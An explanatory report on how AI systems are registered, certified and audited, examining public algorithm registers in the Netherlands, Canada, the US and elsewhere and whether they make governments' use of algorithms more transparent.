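# Registering, certifying and auditing AI systems: what each can verify and whether registration adds transparency

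## What registering, certifying and auditing an AI system mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that turns data into predictions, rankings, text or decisions, usually after being trained on many past examples. Welfare offices use AI systems to choose which files to inspect, employers use them to sort job applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. Registration, certification and auditing all give outsiders information about such systems. Registering a system means entering it on a list, along with specified facts about it. Certifying it means that an independent body confirms it meets a written standard. Auditing it means examining it against stated criteria and reaching a reasoned conclusion. Regulators of medicines, securities and electrical goods relied on all three long before lawmakers applied them to AI.

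Registration, certification and auditing all address the same problem, which is that the people who make or run an AI system know things about it that nobody else does, such as what data they trained it on, how often it errs and for whom, and what complaints they received and how they responded. Economists call this an information asymmetry. *AI Certification* (2021) divides it into a selection problem, which is identifying a good supplier, and a monitoring problem, which is checking that the supplier keeps to what it agreed. Some of the hidden facts are "credence" attributes, which a customer cannot judge even after using the product but an expert could. For example, a tester could find out whether a hiring tool marks women down by submitting enough applications. Others are "Potemkin" attributes, which no outsider can detect without information from inside the company, such as whether the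 developer deleted the data it promised to delete.

Governments are often no better able than customers to judge AI's risks. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, observed that a handful of companies hold most of the knowledge about those risks. Legislators who want to regulate these companies depend on them for expertise.

### Register entries and licences

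A register entry is a statement by the registrant. Someone in the company or public office fills in a form with the system's name, owner and purpose, and perhaps a description of the data. The set of fields on the form is called the register's schema. The keeper of the register checks whether the form is complete and adds the entry to a list, which may be published or reserved for officials.

Checking whether the statement is true is a separate and much more expensive job. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) points out that only an in-depth audit could confirm some of the claims developers can make on a form, and that the regulator may lack the authority or staff to carry one out. The paper cites clinical trials in the United States as a warning. Sponsors must record their results in a federal database and can be fined thousands of dollars a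 day for delay. Yet in one sample, almost 55 percent of trials broke the reporting rules, and officials were reluctant to impose penalties.

A registry entry is useful even if no one has checked it. It identifies the system, so an authority that receives two reports of harm can tell whether they concern the same product and whom to call about it. It also puts the registrant's statements on record, which creates liability for false ones. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after registration requirements were introduced.

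A licence differs from all of these because it lifts a prohibition. Many registration laws also require filing before the activity starts, but a registrant who has filed may go ahead without waiting for approval. An applicant for a licence must wait for an authority to review the case and may be refused. Official names do not reliably show which is which. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, for example, but only after weighing their costs and benefits, so the registration is effectively a licence.

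### Certificates

A certificate is a finding that a standard is met. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the steps behind it in the vocabulary of the international standard ISO/IEC 17000. Conformity assessment is the general name for such procedures, and in EU product law it is the name for the checks a product must pass before sale. The process starts with specified requirements. Someone then gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit. Someone reviews the evidence and decides whether it shows that the product meets the requirements. If it does, they issue a statement saying so, called an "attestation". Periodic repeat checks, which the standard calls surveillance, keep the statement valid.

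The same vocabulary distinguishes those who do the checking by their interest in the outcome. The first party supplies the product, the second party has an interest in using it, as a customer does, and a third party is independent of both. An attestation issued by the supplier is called a declaration, and only a third party can issue a certificate. Carnahan and Phelps add that a declaration generally suffices where a failure would do little damage, or where the law can punish suppliers and pull bad products from the market. The scheme has no category for people who are affected by a product but neither supply nor use it, such as a claimant whose file an office ranks with purchased software. When the office checks the software for itself, it does so as a customer.

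The value of a certificate depends on its standard and scope, neither of which its logo shows. Carnahan and Phelps remark that if buyers want to know whether a coffee pot is electrically safe, a standard that covers the cord but omits the heating element will not help them. It matters equally whether the certificate covers a product or an organisation's management system. To certify a management system, an auditor compares the organisation's policies and procedures with the standard, within an agreed scope, and then checks whether staff follow them. A company can therefore hold a management-system certificate and sell a bad product. Neither kind of certificate is a warranty. *Attestation*, from the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, reproduces the 2020 wording of ISO/IEC 17000, under which the assurance does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee.

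### Audits

Under ISO/IEC 17000, an auditor works independently and methodically, gathers records and other evidence, judges how far the evidence meets a given set of requirements, and documents the work. Many audits gather evidence for a certificate, but an audit can also stand alone, and its report can then give more information than a certificate. A certificate in effect records only a pass. Certifiers publish lists of the organisations that passed, so outsiders cannot tell a company that failed from one that never applied. An audit report can record a failure, or a pass with reservations, and give the reasons.

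*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two tasks within an audit. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a developer used in training. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. The audit report should then give the scope, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, how much confidence they deserve, recommendations, and the conditions under which the conclusions hold. Stating those conditions guards against what accountants call the expectations gap, where the public thinks an audit guarantees, for example, the absence of fraud, when the auditor had a much narrower task.

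A company's own staff can audit its AI system (a first-party audit), a government agency can audit a tool it is thinking of buying (second-party), or an outsider can audit a system so that others can rely on the findings (third-party). Guha and colleagues, borrowing from financial accounting, count an auditor as independent only if it receives nothing from the company except the audit fee. A stricter definition would allow no payment from the company at all, as with public inspectors.

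Every audit also needs a standard to check against. Financial auditing has one set of rules for how companies report revenue and debts, and another for how auditors check those reports. AI auditing has too few rules of either kind.

### A tool that ranks benefit claimants

In a hypothetical city, the welfare office pays benefits to 40,000 people. It buys software that scores every claimant for the likelihood of fraud, and each month caseworkers investigate the 500 with the highest scores. Mistakes in this setting can cause severe harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of families.

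A reader of the register entry would learn that the tool exists, which office runs it, who sold it, and that it "supports the selection of files for review". The entry might also list the kinds of data the tool uses and state that a human makes the final decision. The welfare office supplies all of this information. The entry will not include error rates unless the schema requires them, and the statement about the human decision will not show whether or how often caseworkers overrule the score.

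Suppose the vendor also holds a management-system certificate. This means a third party has found that the vendor has procedures for recording risks, testing its products and handling complaints, and that it follows them. The certificate does not cover the welfare office, which decided to investigate 500 people a month. A product certificate would cover the tool itself, but probably only as the vendor submitted it and with the vendor's test data, so it would probably not show whether the tool works on this city's claimants.

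An auditor with access to a year of case files could go further. Suppose the office investigated 6,000 people and found fraud in 900 cases. It investigated 2,000 of the city's 8,000 single-parent claimants and found 300 frauds, and it investigated 4,000 of the other 32,000 claimants and found 600. The hit rate is 15 percent in both groups, so the tool treats them equally by that measure. But single parents were about twice as likely to go through an investigation that found nothing: 1,700 of them did (21 percent), compared with 3,400 of the other claimants (11 percent).

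Both calculations are correct, and the auditor's criterion determines which one settles whether the tool discriminates. Guha and colleagues therefore expect very different audits if the only requirement is that a system "does not discriminate". If the law instead fixes a single metric, a system can pass it and still be biased in another way, and some definitions of fairness cannot hold at the same time.

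The audit would also have limits. Nobody knows how much fraud there was among the 34,000 people the office left alone, unless it also investigated some of them at random. The audit's figures describe only last year's version of the software. And an auditor assigned to measure error rates will not consider whether a city should rank its poorest residents by suspicion at all.

### Who learns and who can act

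Transparency means that someone can learn a fact about a system, and oversight means that someone can act on that fact by ordering a correction, refusing to buy, withdrawing the system or overturning a decision. Either can exist without the other. Officials can act on what a confidential register contains, even though the public can't read it. A public register informs people but provides no oversight if no authority can act on its contents.

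So it matters who reads a register. A public register is open to everyone, but its readers tend to be journalists, researchers and campaigners. The claimant in the example can use the entry only if she also learns that the tool picked her and has somewhere to appeal. Guha and colleagues use "registration" only for filing with the government and call publication "disclosure". They think disclosure helps most when it informs private decisions, and registration when it informs government decisions. Publication can backfire when there is no decision for it to inform. In experiments they cite, advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest went on to give more biased advice, and their clients found it harder to turn the advice down.

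Certificates are mainly for buyers and market authorities, who can make them a condition of purchase or sale. Because a certificate stands in for the evidence, buyers and authorities don't have to judge that evidence themselves, but a person affected by the system has very little to dispute. Audit reports often come in two versions. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full text to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted copy. The board can act on the findings, but it also has the strongest motive to keep unwelcome ones quiet.

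Brundage and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and most readers could not interpret them anyway. Several of them work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, so they have some stake in the conclusion. Their argument is still a good one for companies building the most capable models, but it applies less well to a welfare office. The office may reply that cheats will adapt if it publishes the factors behind the score, and Guha and colleagues accept that disclosure can help people manipulate a system. That is a reason to withhold the factors, but not the number of people the office investigated without finding any wrongdoing.

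Guha and colleagues mainly ask whether a government could make these instruments work. They call a proposal technically feasible if engineers agree on a method for doing what the rule requires, and institutionally feasible if the executive has the capacity to run it. Even a feasible rule can miss the harm that prompted it, or serve one value at the expense of another, as when privacy rules leave an auditor without the personal data needed to test for bias. They conclude that disclosure rules may require information that nobody can collect, and fail where nobody can verify it. They consider registration well suited to filling gaps in a regulator's knowledge, but thresholds based on a model's size are a poor guide to danger, and there could be more models than the regulator's staff could handle. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, already held more than 120,000. They warn most strongly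 about licensing, because it needs a safety standard for models that have no fixed use and tends to protect established companies. They are most hopeful about third-party audits, which could test industry's claims without a drastic expansion of government, provided that a public body oversees the auditors. They also recommend a system for reporting harmful incidents. The article concerns the US federal government and leaves political feasibility aside. Much of its evidence comes from food labels, medicines and company accounts, so its verdicts on AI are largely forecasts.

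## How a public algorithm register is built and filled

Public bodies used software to score and sort people for years before anyone kept a list of the tools. In *Beyond the "Black Box"*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, Murad (2021) observed that many citizens did not know an algorithm helped decide their access to benefits, and that the facts often came out only when public interest groups exposed a failure. The best-known case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the Dutch government cites when explaining why it keeps a register (for example, in Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success*, 2026).

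Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020 (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, 2026). In 2021, the UK issued its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies complete for each tool. The Dutch national register opened in December 2022 and absorbed Amsterdam's at the start of 2025. In the United States, the president ordered federal agencies in December 2020 to list their uses of AI, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. Canada's federal government published its first register in 2025.

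Few countries require officials to register their uses of AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that 35 of the 36 governments it surveyed used AI somewhere. Only three reported a mandatory list of uses, and ten more kept a voluntary one, as Das and Guha note in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026). The US inventories are compulsory for federal agencies. The UK standard has been compulsory for central government departments since 2024, under government policy rather than statute. It is less clear that Canada's register is compulsory.

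The Dutch register is voluntary. In September 2025 the junior interior minister told parliament in a letter that the time was not yet right for a legal duty to register (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). Dutch ministries had by then promised to register all their high-risk AI by the end of the year, so they are under political pressure to register even without a law.

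### What counts as an algorithm

The Sociale Verzekeringsbank (SVB) pays state pensions and child benefit in the Netherlands. It builds risk profiles from its data, and its enforcement staff may investigate people who fit a profile. Someone had to decide that this practice involved an algorithm before it could appear in a register.

The SVB's method is a decision tree, a fixed series of rules. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from inputs how to generate outputs. According to Peljto and colleagues, the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude linear and logistic regression from that definition but include rule-based expert systems, and the Commission concedes that nobody can draw up an exhaustive list. A register that uses this definition could therefore miss simple scoring and eligibility rules that do serious harm.

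The Dutch interior ministry avoided this problem by opening its register to algorithms of any kind. Each public body sorts its own entries into high-risk AI systems, "impactful" algorithms and others. An algorithm is impactful if it has direct legal effects on people or organisations, or if it influences how the government categorises a person or group, according to *IAMA versie februari 2026* (2026), a Dutch tool for assessing effects on human rights. The SVB put its profiles in this category. In December 2025 the register held 1,214 entries, of which 31 were high-risk AI, 572 impactful and 611 other, according to a later letter to parliament, also printed as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). A register limited to high-risk AI would have held only those 31 entries and left out the SVB's profiles.

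Officials also have to recognise an algorithm when someone asks about it. Domagala, Pénicaud and Chignard, in *Open Algorithms*, quote a French civil servant who was told "we don't have algorithms" because the agencies were picturing super-machines. The civil servant then asked whether they had procedures so systematic that entering data produced a result that informed a decision. New York City chose a narrower test, under which a tool had to rely on complex data analysis, support an agency's decisions and have a material effect on the public. A simple points table would probably fail the requirement for complex analysis, even if it had a material effect on the people it scored.

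Someone must then decide how much of the surrounding process one entry should cover. Murad calls this the "unit of disclosure" and argues that it should be the whole decision-making system, not just the algorithm in a narrow technical sense. For the SVB, the narrow unit would be the decision tree. The wide unit would also include the choice of which risks to profile, the staff who investigate, and the decision to cut or keep a benefit. In the earlier welfare office example, only the wide unit would include the rule that caseworkers investigate 500 people a month, which determines how many innocent claimants they investigate.

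The choice of which systems to register is also political. Cath and Jansen, whose critique Peljto and colleagues summarise, found that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontroversial municipal uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

The number of entries is a poor measure of the number of algorithms, because an entry doesn't always correspond to one algorithm. Under the Dutch rules an entry may cover only one organisation, so if fifty towns use the same product, they should file fifty entries. The SVB, however, described all its risk profiles in a single entry.

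### Which bodies report, and when

In December 2025, 500 Dutch public organisations had an account with the register, but only 300 had published anything. Four months later, Digital Government referred to "more than 500 participating government organisations", which looks more like a count of accounts than of contributors. A 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. A missing entry is hard to interpret, because a small town may have no relevant algorithm or may never have checked whether it has one.

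Purchased software is especially easy to miss. In October 2026, Gemeente.nu, a Dutch news site for local government, reported that purchased algorithms were a blind spot and that register entries were incomplete (*Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek*).

Those who set up a register must also decide which stages of a system's life it should cover. Dutch bodies may list algorithms that are still in development or already retired, but they don't have to. Campaigners for early registration argue that residents can influence a system only if they hear of it before it goes live. Lorenz, who designed a proposed national register for Germany, would include only systems that are or have been in use, because Lorenz found that only a quarter of the systems listed on an existing German platform were operational. A register could address both concerns by including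 planned systems and labelling them clearly. Eurocities, a network of European cities, does this in its standard, which has seven stages from planned to retired.

### Which fields the form contains

The Dutch form has 32 fields in four groups: general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. The interior ministry (MinBZK) explains each one in its *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024). A public body cannot publish an entry without a name, a short description, the organisation, the status, a contact address and the category. It can leave nearly everything else blank, because no law requires an answer.

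The website marks some blank fields and hides others. If a body leaves out the data, the risk management or the impact assessment, the website displays "field not filled in". Other fields disappear when they are empty, including the description of the legal basis, the link to an impact assessment and the explanation of why the body did not carry one out. Someone who has never seen the form would not know that the ministry had invited an explanation.

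Eurocities developed its standard with nine cities, and it is more demanding than the Dutch one in several places. The Dutch form has a single field for the data used to build or run the algorithm, while Eurocities requires cities to describe the two separately. The distinction matters because a model trained on past investigations can reproduce the investigators' habits, even if the data it receives today look harmless. Eurocities also has an optional field for whether the data contain biases and how the city compensates for them. The Dutch form has no such field, although the ministry's guidance on risk management mentions discrimination as an example. Eurocities requires cities to describe how people can object, while the Dutch form requires only an address for questions. The ministry's guidance mentions the right to object in sample reasoning about a car that scans for unpaid parking.

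"Required" is too strong a word for the Eurocities scheme, since cities join voluntarily and can answer every question in free prose. Peljto and colleagues also point out that neither form has a place to attach a model card or a datasheet, the standard technical summaries of a model and its training data. Such a field would give specialists more detail, while general readers could stop at the entry.

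### Who fills it in and keeps it current

The body that uses the algorithm writes the entry. The ministry offers help, but under the December letter each organisation is responsible for the accuracy and completeness of its entries. The minister has commissioned the government's internal audit service to examine the quality of the entries in 2026.

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), a regulator with 15 algorithms in the register, described the work of registering them in Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026). Its staff first had to agree on what an algorithm was, and they updated their internal list as they went. They describe some tools only in broad terms, leaving out sources and specific methods, to avoid helping companies evade supervision. The Dutch form has no field for stating that an entry omits something, so readers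 cannot tell whether a vague description is due to caution or lack of effort.

Every entry shows the date of its last change, but the form has no field for the next review. A recently changed entry can still be incomplete. In mid-April 2026 the Algorithm Register listed 1,424 results, and seven of the ten most recently changed had no impact assessment filled in. One of the seven was an AI system for matching job candidates, which its owner had classed as high-risk. Someone may have carried out an assessment without recording it in the register, and some tools don't need one, for example because they use no personal data.

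### The SVB's entry, field by field

In the Algorithm Register's machine-translated English version, the SVB's entry is titled *Prevention & enforcement*. It is one of the fuller entries, but The Hague's entry for a tool that checks eligibility for benefits, *Application for benefits assistance bbz maintenance*, has neither a start date nor an impact assessment.

The general fields give the policy area, an email address, the status "in use" and a start date of 2017, so the SVB had been profiling people for about five years before a national register existed. An outsider can test the email address by writing to it, and might find evidence of the start date in old annual reports. The entry was last changed in October 2024.

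The SVB explains under "goal and impact" that it wants to prevent and detect errors and misuse, and that a person who fits a profile is more likely to be investigated. It does not say how many people it selects or what share of investigations find something wrong, and the form has no field for either.

Under the ministry's guidance, the "considerations" field should give the advantages and disadvantages of the algorithm and the alternatives. The SVB gives none of these. It writes that the law determines which data it may use, that lawyers check each profile, and that a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is "still to come". A DPIA is an analysis of risks to people's privacy and other rights, which EU law requires before risky uses of personal data. But the SVB lists a DPIA in the field for impact assessments. Perhaps it finished the assessment later and updated only one of the two fields.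 Readers can see the contradiction, but the entry doesn't link to the document, so they would have to ask the SVB to resolve it.

The fields on human intervention and risk management describe internal procedures. Staff choose how to investigate each case, and they compare the data with the person's actual situation. Each profile goes through a legal test and an ethical test, and the SVB checks for discrimination using a framework from the Dutch human rights institute. An outsider can read a published framework, but would need the test reports and case files to check whether the SVB applied it properly.

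The legal basis is the easiest part to check. The SVB cites four benefit schemes, an article of the law on the administration of benefits, and an article of the EU's data protection regulation. Anyone can look these up, and a lawyer could argue about whether they permit profiling.

The data field is the most informative part of the entry for a careful reader. The SVB writes that its profiles almost always rest on behaviour, such as moving house, and not on personal characteristics. It rules out race, nationality, religion and several other criteria, and sometimes uses age where it sees an objective justification. Its examples of criteria include the number of people registered at an address, having a partner abroad, and being married, which is not clearly behaviour. A partner abroad is probably more common among people with a migration background, so that criterion could pick them out without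 mentioning nationality. The SVB's assurance covers only direct discrimination, so it doesn't address this possibility. An outsider can raise this objection from the entry alone, but settling it would take figures on who the SVB selected and what it found.

The technical description is only "Decision tree (rule-based)", though the ministry's guidance calls for the input, the workings and the output. The SVB notes that the criteria differ between profiles but does not say how many profiles the entry covers. A pensioner can't tell from the entry which criteria might apply to her.

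### Registers in 72 countries

Das and Guha compared the Dutch register with others elsewhere. In June and July 2026 they searched for national and transnational lists, excluding those of single cities, and gathered 8,368 records from 17 registers and inventories covering 72 countries. The records cover fewer than 8,368 different systems, because one system can appear in several lists. Each list had its own columns, so Das and Guha matched them by meaning to 23 common fields. They treated two of the transnational lists as one, which left 16 sets of columns to compare.

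All 16 datasets include the system's name and the responsible organisation. Fifteen include the type of technology, and 14 include a description and a stage of development. Fields that would help someone challenge a system are much rarer. Only the US schema has a field for appeals. The Netherlands and the US have one for risks, France and the Netherlands for the legal basis, and France and the US for external evaluation. These counts depend on how Das and Guha coded the datasets. For example, the UK's template has a heading for appeals and review, so the count for appeals is probably too low.

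Das and Guha distinguish structural omissions, where the form never contained a field, from reporting omissions, where an official left a field empty. The keeper of a register can fix a structural omission by redesigning the form, but somebody has to follow up with officials to fix a reporting omission.

The US inventory shows why both the number of fields and the share filled in need counting. It has 21 of the 23 fields, the most of any list, but on average agencies had filled in only 54.9 percent of them. Argentina's list has five fields and Singapore's eight, and both were 100 percent complete. The US has the lowest completion rate, but its average record still has about eleven or twelve answers, more than twice as many as an Argentine one. Across all the lists, 61.5 percent of the available fields were complete for every record, and 12.8 percent were less than half complete.

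Governments do not seem to be settling on a common set of fields. Das and Guha measured the similarity of each pair of schemas as the number of fields they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.53, where 1 means identical. Schemas introduced within two years of each other scored 0.54 and those further apart 0.50, a difference small enough to be chance.

The lists also differ in what they include. Systems in development made up 44.6 percent of the US inventory and 44 percent of Canada's, while 91 percent of Dutch records described systems in use. The length of these lists is therefore a poor basis for ranking governments' use of AI.

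Das and Guha then looked at countries that appear in both a national and a transnational list. A computer search found 490 possible matches, of which they confirmed 81 by hand. The table gives the main results. The transnational list is the European Commission's Public Sector Tech Watch, except for the United States, where it is a combined list from the Policy Innovation Lab and the US Agency for International Development.

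| Country | Records in national list | Records in transnational list | Confirmed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 |
| United States | 3,611 | 10 | 1 |

Comparisons for Mexico, Uruguay and the UK also produced no matches, but the transnational list had only two to four records for each. Some of the gaps in the table are surely missed matches, since the same system can have different names in different languages and nobody has a complete list to check against. Differences in scope explain some of the rest. The Dutch register accepts any algorithm, whereas Das and Guha kept only the transnational records in which AI was the main technology. Even so, they could find only 9 of the 168 Dutch systems from the transnational list in the national register, which has 1,507 entries. A researcher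 who relied on either list alone would miss much of what the Dutch government uses.

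## Whether public registers have made governments more transparent

Amsterdam and Helsinki expected their registers to help both residents and officials. *Public AI Registers* (Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio, 2020), the white paper that accompanied the launch, argued that all residents should be able to find out how algorithms affect their lives and give their opinion. Journalists, scientists and politicians could use the same entries to scrutinise the city. Officials would benefit from having to write down the assumptions and risks behind each system. The white paper acknowledged that for many government algorithms this information did not exist, or only the development team had it. It described a register as a necessary foundation for dealing with biased data and harmful algorithms, not as a cure for them. Haataja headed the company that developed the two registers, as *Transparency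 for Smart Cities*, a news item on the launch, noted, and so had a commercial interest in other cities adopting the idea.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi was more enthusiastic in an editorial published within a month of the launch. He praised the registers for presenting AI as an ordinary public utility and argued that officials would make better choices simply because someone might be watching, which implies that a register can do good even if hardly anybody reads it.

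### The objection to the first registers

Cath and Jansen (2021) replied to Floridi in *Dutch Comfort*, drawing on their fieldwork in the Netherlands. At the time, the two registers had eight entries. Helsinki's five were mostly chatbots. Amsterdam's three were a system for checking parked cars, a program that sends complaints about public space to the right department, and a model that estimates how likely it is that someone is illegally letting a home to tourists. Haataja and colleagues had counted more than thirty AI projects in the two cities, so the registers covered about a quarter of them at best, although some projects were probably too early in development to list.

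Cath and Jansen describe these uses as largely uncontentious, which fits the chatbots better than the holiday-let model, since that model scores people for a suspected offence. But they are right that systems for welfare fraud and policing are missing from the registers.

Amsterdam's register also listed only systems the city itself ran. Its parking entry covered the city's scanning cars but left out the commercial ones on the same streets. The register included an experiment in monitoring crowds by the way people walk, but not the police trials of facial recognition in the same places. A resident who relied on it would have underestimated the surveillance in her neighbourhood. During 2021 the city removed two entries from the register's homepage, including the one on crowd monitoring, and Cath and Jansen could not tell why.

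They worry most about a thin register's effect on public debate, which they call "ethics theater", after the security theatre of visible checks that make travellers feel safe without making them safer. A city publishes a few harmless entries, and commentators praise its openness in ways that extend to unlisted systems. Registration also usually comes after the city has built the system, so residents can discuss how it works but have missed the debate about whether to have it.

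*Dutch Comfort* is a commentary, and Cath and Jansen did not measure whether the registers had reassured anyone. They called the registers a laudable first step but thought it too early to judge their benefits. They also thought it unlikely that cities would ever add their most sensitive systems, a prediction that later evidence can test.

### Sensitive systems in later registers

The prediction was too pessimistic, because governments have registered some of the systems they use to scrutinise people. The Dutch national register now includes the risk profiles that the SVB, the social insurance agency, uses to help decide whose benefits to investigate. A Dutch city studied in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) has published an entry for the software its caseworkers use to assess welfare claims, and labels the software high-risk. Canada's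 border agency has registered a tool that flags travellers and goods as high-risk.

Coverage is still patchy, and the gaps are often in the places Cath and Jansen pointed to. At the end of 2024, the Dutch transparency group Open State (2024) reported that public bodies had published only 2 percent of the estimated number of high-impact government algorithms in the national register's first two years. Since nobody has a full list of those algorithms, the true share could be quite different. Open State also reported that the ministries together had supplied only 4 percent of the entries, although one of them runs the register. That figure does not depend on the estimate. According to Gemeente.nu's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt voor AI- en algoritmerisico's*, the growth in registration came mainly from the four largest cities.

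Germany has no national register, so Peljto and colleagues examined the two platforms that come closest. They found that neither listed any systems from the Federal Criminal Police or the Federal Police, despite credible reports that German law enforcement uses AI.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in Canada's first federal AI register. Only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies had contributed, though some of the others may have no AI to report. The immigration department uses a tool called Chinook to process applications for visas and for study and work permits. Lawyers and researchers had raised concerns about Chinook for years, but the register has no entry under that name, so an applicant who searches for it by name will not find it. Das and colleagues could not establish whether the department had left it out or listed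 it under another name.

### What the entries leave out

Das and colleagues sorted the content of the Canadian entries using a framework that separates the algorithm, the office procedures around it and the judgment of the staff who use it. One researcher coded the descriptions, and the rest of the team discussed and revised the codes. They did not calculate how often independent coders would agree, so the numbers they took directly from the register are more reliable than their interpretations of its wording.

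The register lists government employees as the users of about 86 percent of the systems. The government presents the register as a way to make public service more efficient, and many entries do describe routine office software for searching, summarising or translating documents. But the user field records who operates a system, which is a poor guide to whom it affects. Border officers use Fuzzy Search, for example, but it affects the travellers it flags. Fuzzy Search draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The border agency gives almost no information about what officers do with a flag, which could be a hint they may ignore or a trigger for a compulsory search.

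Das and colleagues found similar gaps across the register. Departments rarely describe how they train staff to interpret a system's output or spot its mistakes. Nearly a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses. Some departments describe a tool as a pilot or an experiment, but others mention only gains in speed and accuracy, even for tasks where errors are certain. In one entry, officials say only that a system for checking identity documents works "when certain criteria are met". The form has fields for a system's capabilities and results but none for error rates, review of the output or staff training, so officials can complete it without mentioning them.

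A Canadian directive requires an impact assessment for automated decision systems, and departments are supposed to publish the results. Das and colleagues cite a separate count by Western University researchers, who found a public assessment for only 4 percent of 303 automated tools. The directive may not cover all of those tools, but it is unlikely to exempt nearly all of them.

The register has still been useful to researchers. Das and colleagues used it to count 46 systems supplied by Microsoft, and to show that departments had developed 43 percent of all systems themselves and bought 38 percent from outside suppliers. These figures are politically relevant because the Canadian government says it wants "sovereign" AI that does not depend on foreign companies. Before the register, a researcher would have had to ask each department for this information.

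Peljto and colleagues assessed two German platforms against a checklist based on Lorenz's proposal, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, for a national register. They marked each item as present, partly present, absent or impossible to see from outside. MaKI lists AI in the federal administration, while Plattform Lernende Systeme had 1,305 projects from research, industry and government. Both did fairly well on basic facts such as a system's name and purpose, and badly on risk. MaKI has fields for an assessment of data protection risks, but they were blank, with no explanation, for every system the researchers analysed. Plattform Lernende Systeme had no such fields. Neither platform lets readers comment on a particular entry.

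The German study is better evidence that Germany lacks a public register than that registers fail, because Peljto and colleagues applied a public register's standards to two platforms with other purposes. MaKI is billed as a transparency register, but its full name means "marketplace of AI opportunities", and it mainly helps officials find and reuse each other's software. The second platform promotes German research and innovation. The study also gave every item equal weight, so a missing logo counts as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights.

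### What watchdogs could do with the entries

The people best placed to use a register are those who already investigate governments, but the oversight authorities and campaign groups interviewed for *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) did not find the registers useful. The study draws on 33 policy documents and interviews with 27 people in the Netherlands, including some from public bodies that fill in registers. It found that public bodies chose selectively what to disclose. Peljto and colleagues report from the same research that only 5 percent of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Watchdogs would want this document most, because in it the public body has to argue that a system's benefits justify its intrusions.

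The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) tried to obtain impact assessments for algorithms used by the ten largest Dutch municipalities. It searched for the algorithms in the national register, other public documents and news reports, then requested the assessments under the freedom of information law. According to its full report, eight of the ten municipalities missed the legal deadline for a decision. Its announcement, *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities*, however, names only Nijmegen as having met the request within four weeks. Amsterdam, Utrecht and Groningen also provided documents, but late.

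Bits of Freedom concluded from these documents that municipalities could not always justify using an algorithm. It also found that they often applied the most intrusive systems to people on welfare, teenagers and residents of "problem neighbourhoods", mostly for enforcement. The group campaigns on privacy and would be inclined to read the documents critically, and four cities are a small sample. Still, this is the clearest example in these studies of a register helping someone to scrutinise a government. The register helped the group decide what to ask for, but the group also needed other sources to find the algorithms and a legal right to see the documents.

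De Troya and colleagues asked what an informed group could work out from a single register entry. They used the entry for Avola, the welfare claims software mentioned above, which applies the written rules on eligibility. The entry is good by Dutch standards. It covers the data, the laws the software applies, the caseworker's freedom to decide and the complaints procedure, and it records that the city has assessed the effects on privacy and fundamental rights.

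Eight people from the municipality, civil society groups and the offices of municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between residents and the city, mapped the system around Avola in workshops. The researchers then analysed it with a method from industrial safety that treats an accident as a failure of control. For each part of the system, an analyst asks who is supposed to keep it within safe limits, how that person would learn of a problem, and what they could do about it. With the participants' help, the researchers identified hazards that they could not have seen from the register alone, such as wrongful refusals of benefits, a gradual decline in the software's performance, and claimants unable to contest a wrong decision.

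The researchers did not observe any of these possible failures, and some of the extra knowledge came from municipal staff who already knew the software. But the last hazard is important because it could arise even though the entry describes a complaints procedure. A claimant can know the procedure and still be unable to use it, for example if the decision letter doesn't explain how the software reached its result.

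### The disciplining effect

If watchdogs get so little from registers, the stronger case for registers may be their effect on officials, which Nieuwenhuizen calls a potential disciplining effect. An official who has to state a system's legal basis must look for one, and may discover that nobody had checked before. Questions about risks and human oversight can prompt similar searches. Nieuwenhuizen concludes that registers are not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but are a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the organisations that fill them in. Peljto and colleagues report that a separate set of six case studies at Dutch public organisations produced similar findings.

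This supports what Haataja and colleagues hoped registers would do for officials. Floridi, by contrast, expected officials to behave better because outsiders might look. In Nieuwenhuizen's account, the benefit comes from filling in the form, so a compulsory internal list might achieve much of it without publication. Officials may need a public deadline to get the work done, but nobody has compared internal lists with public registers.

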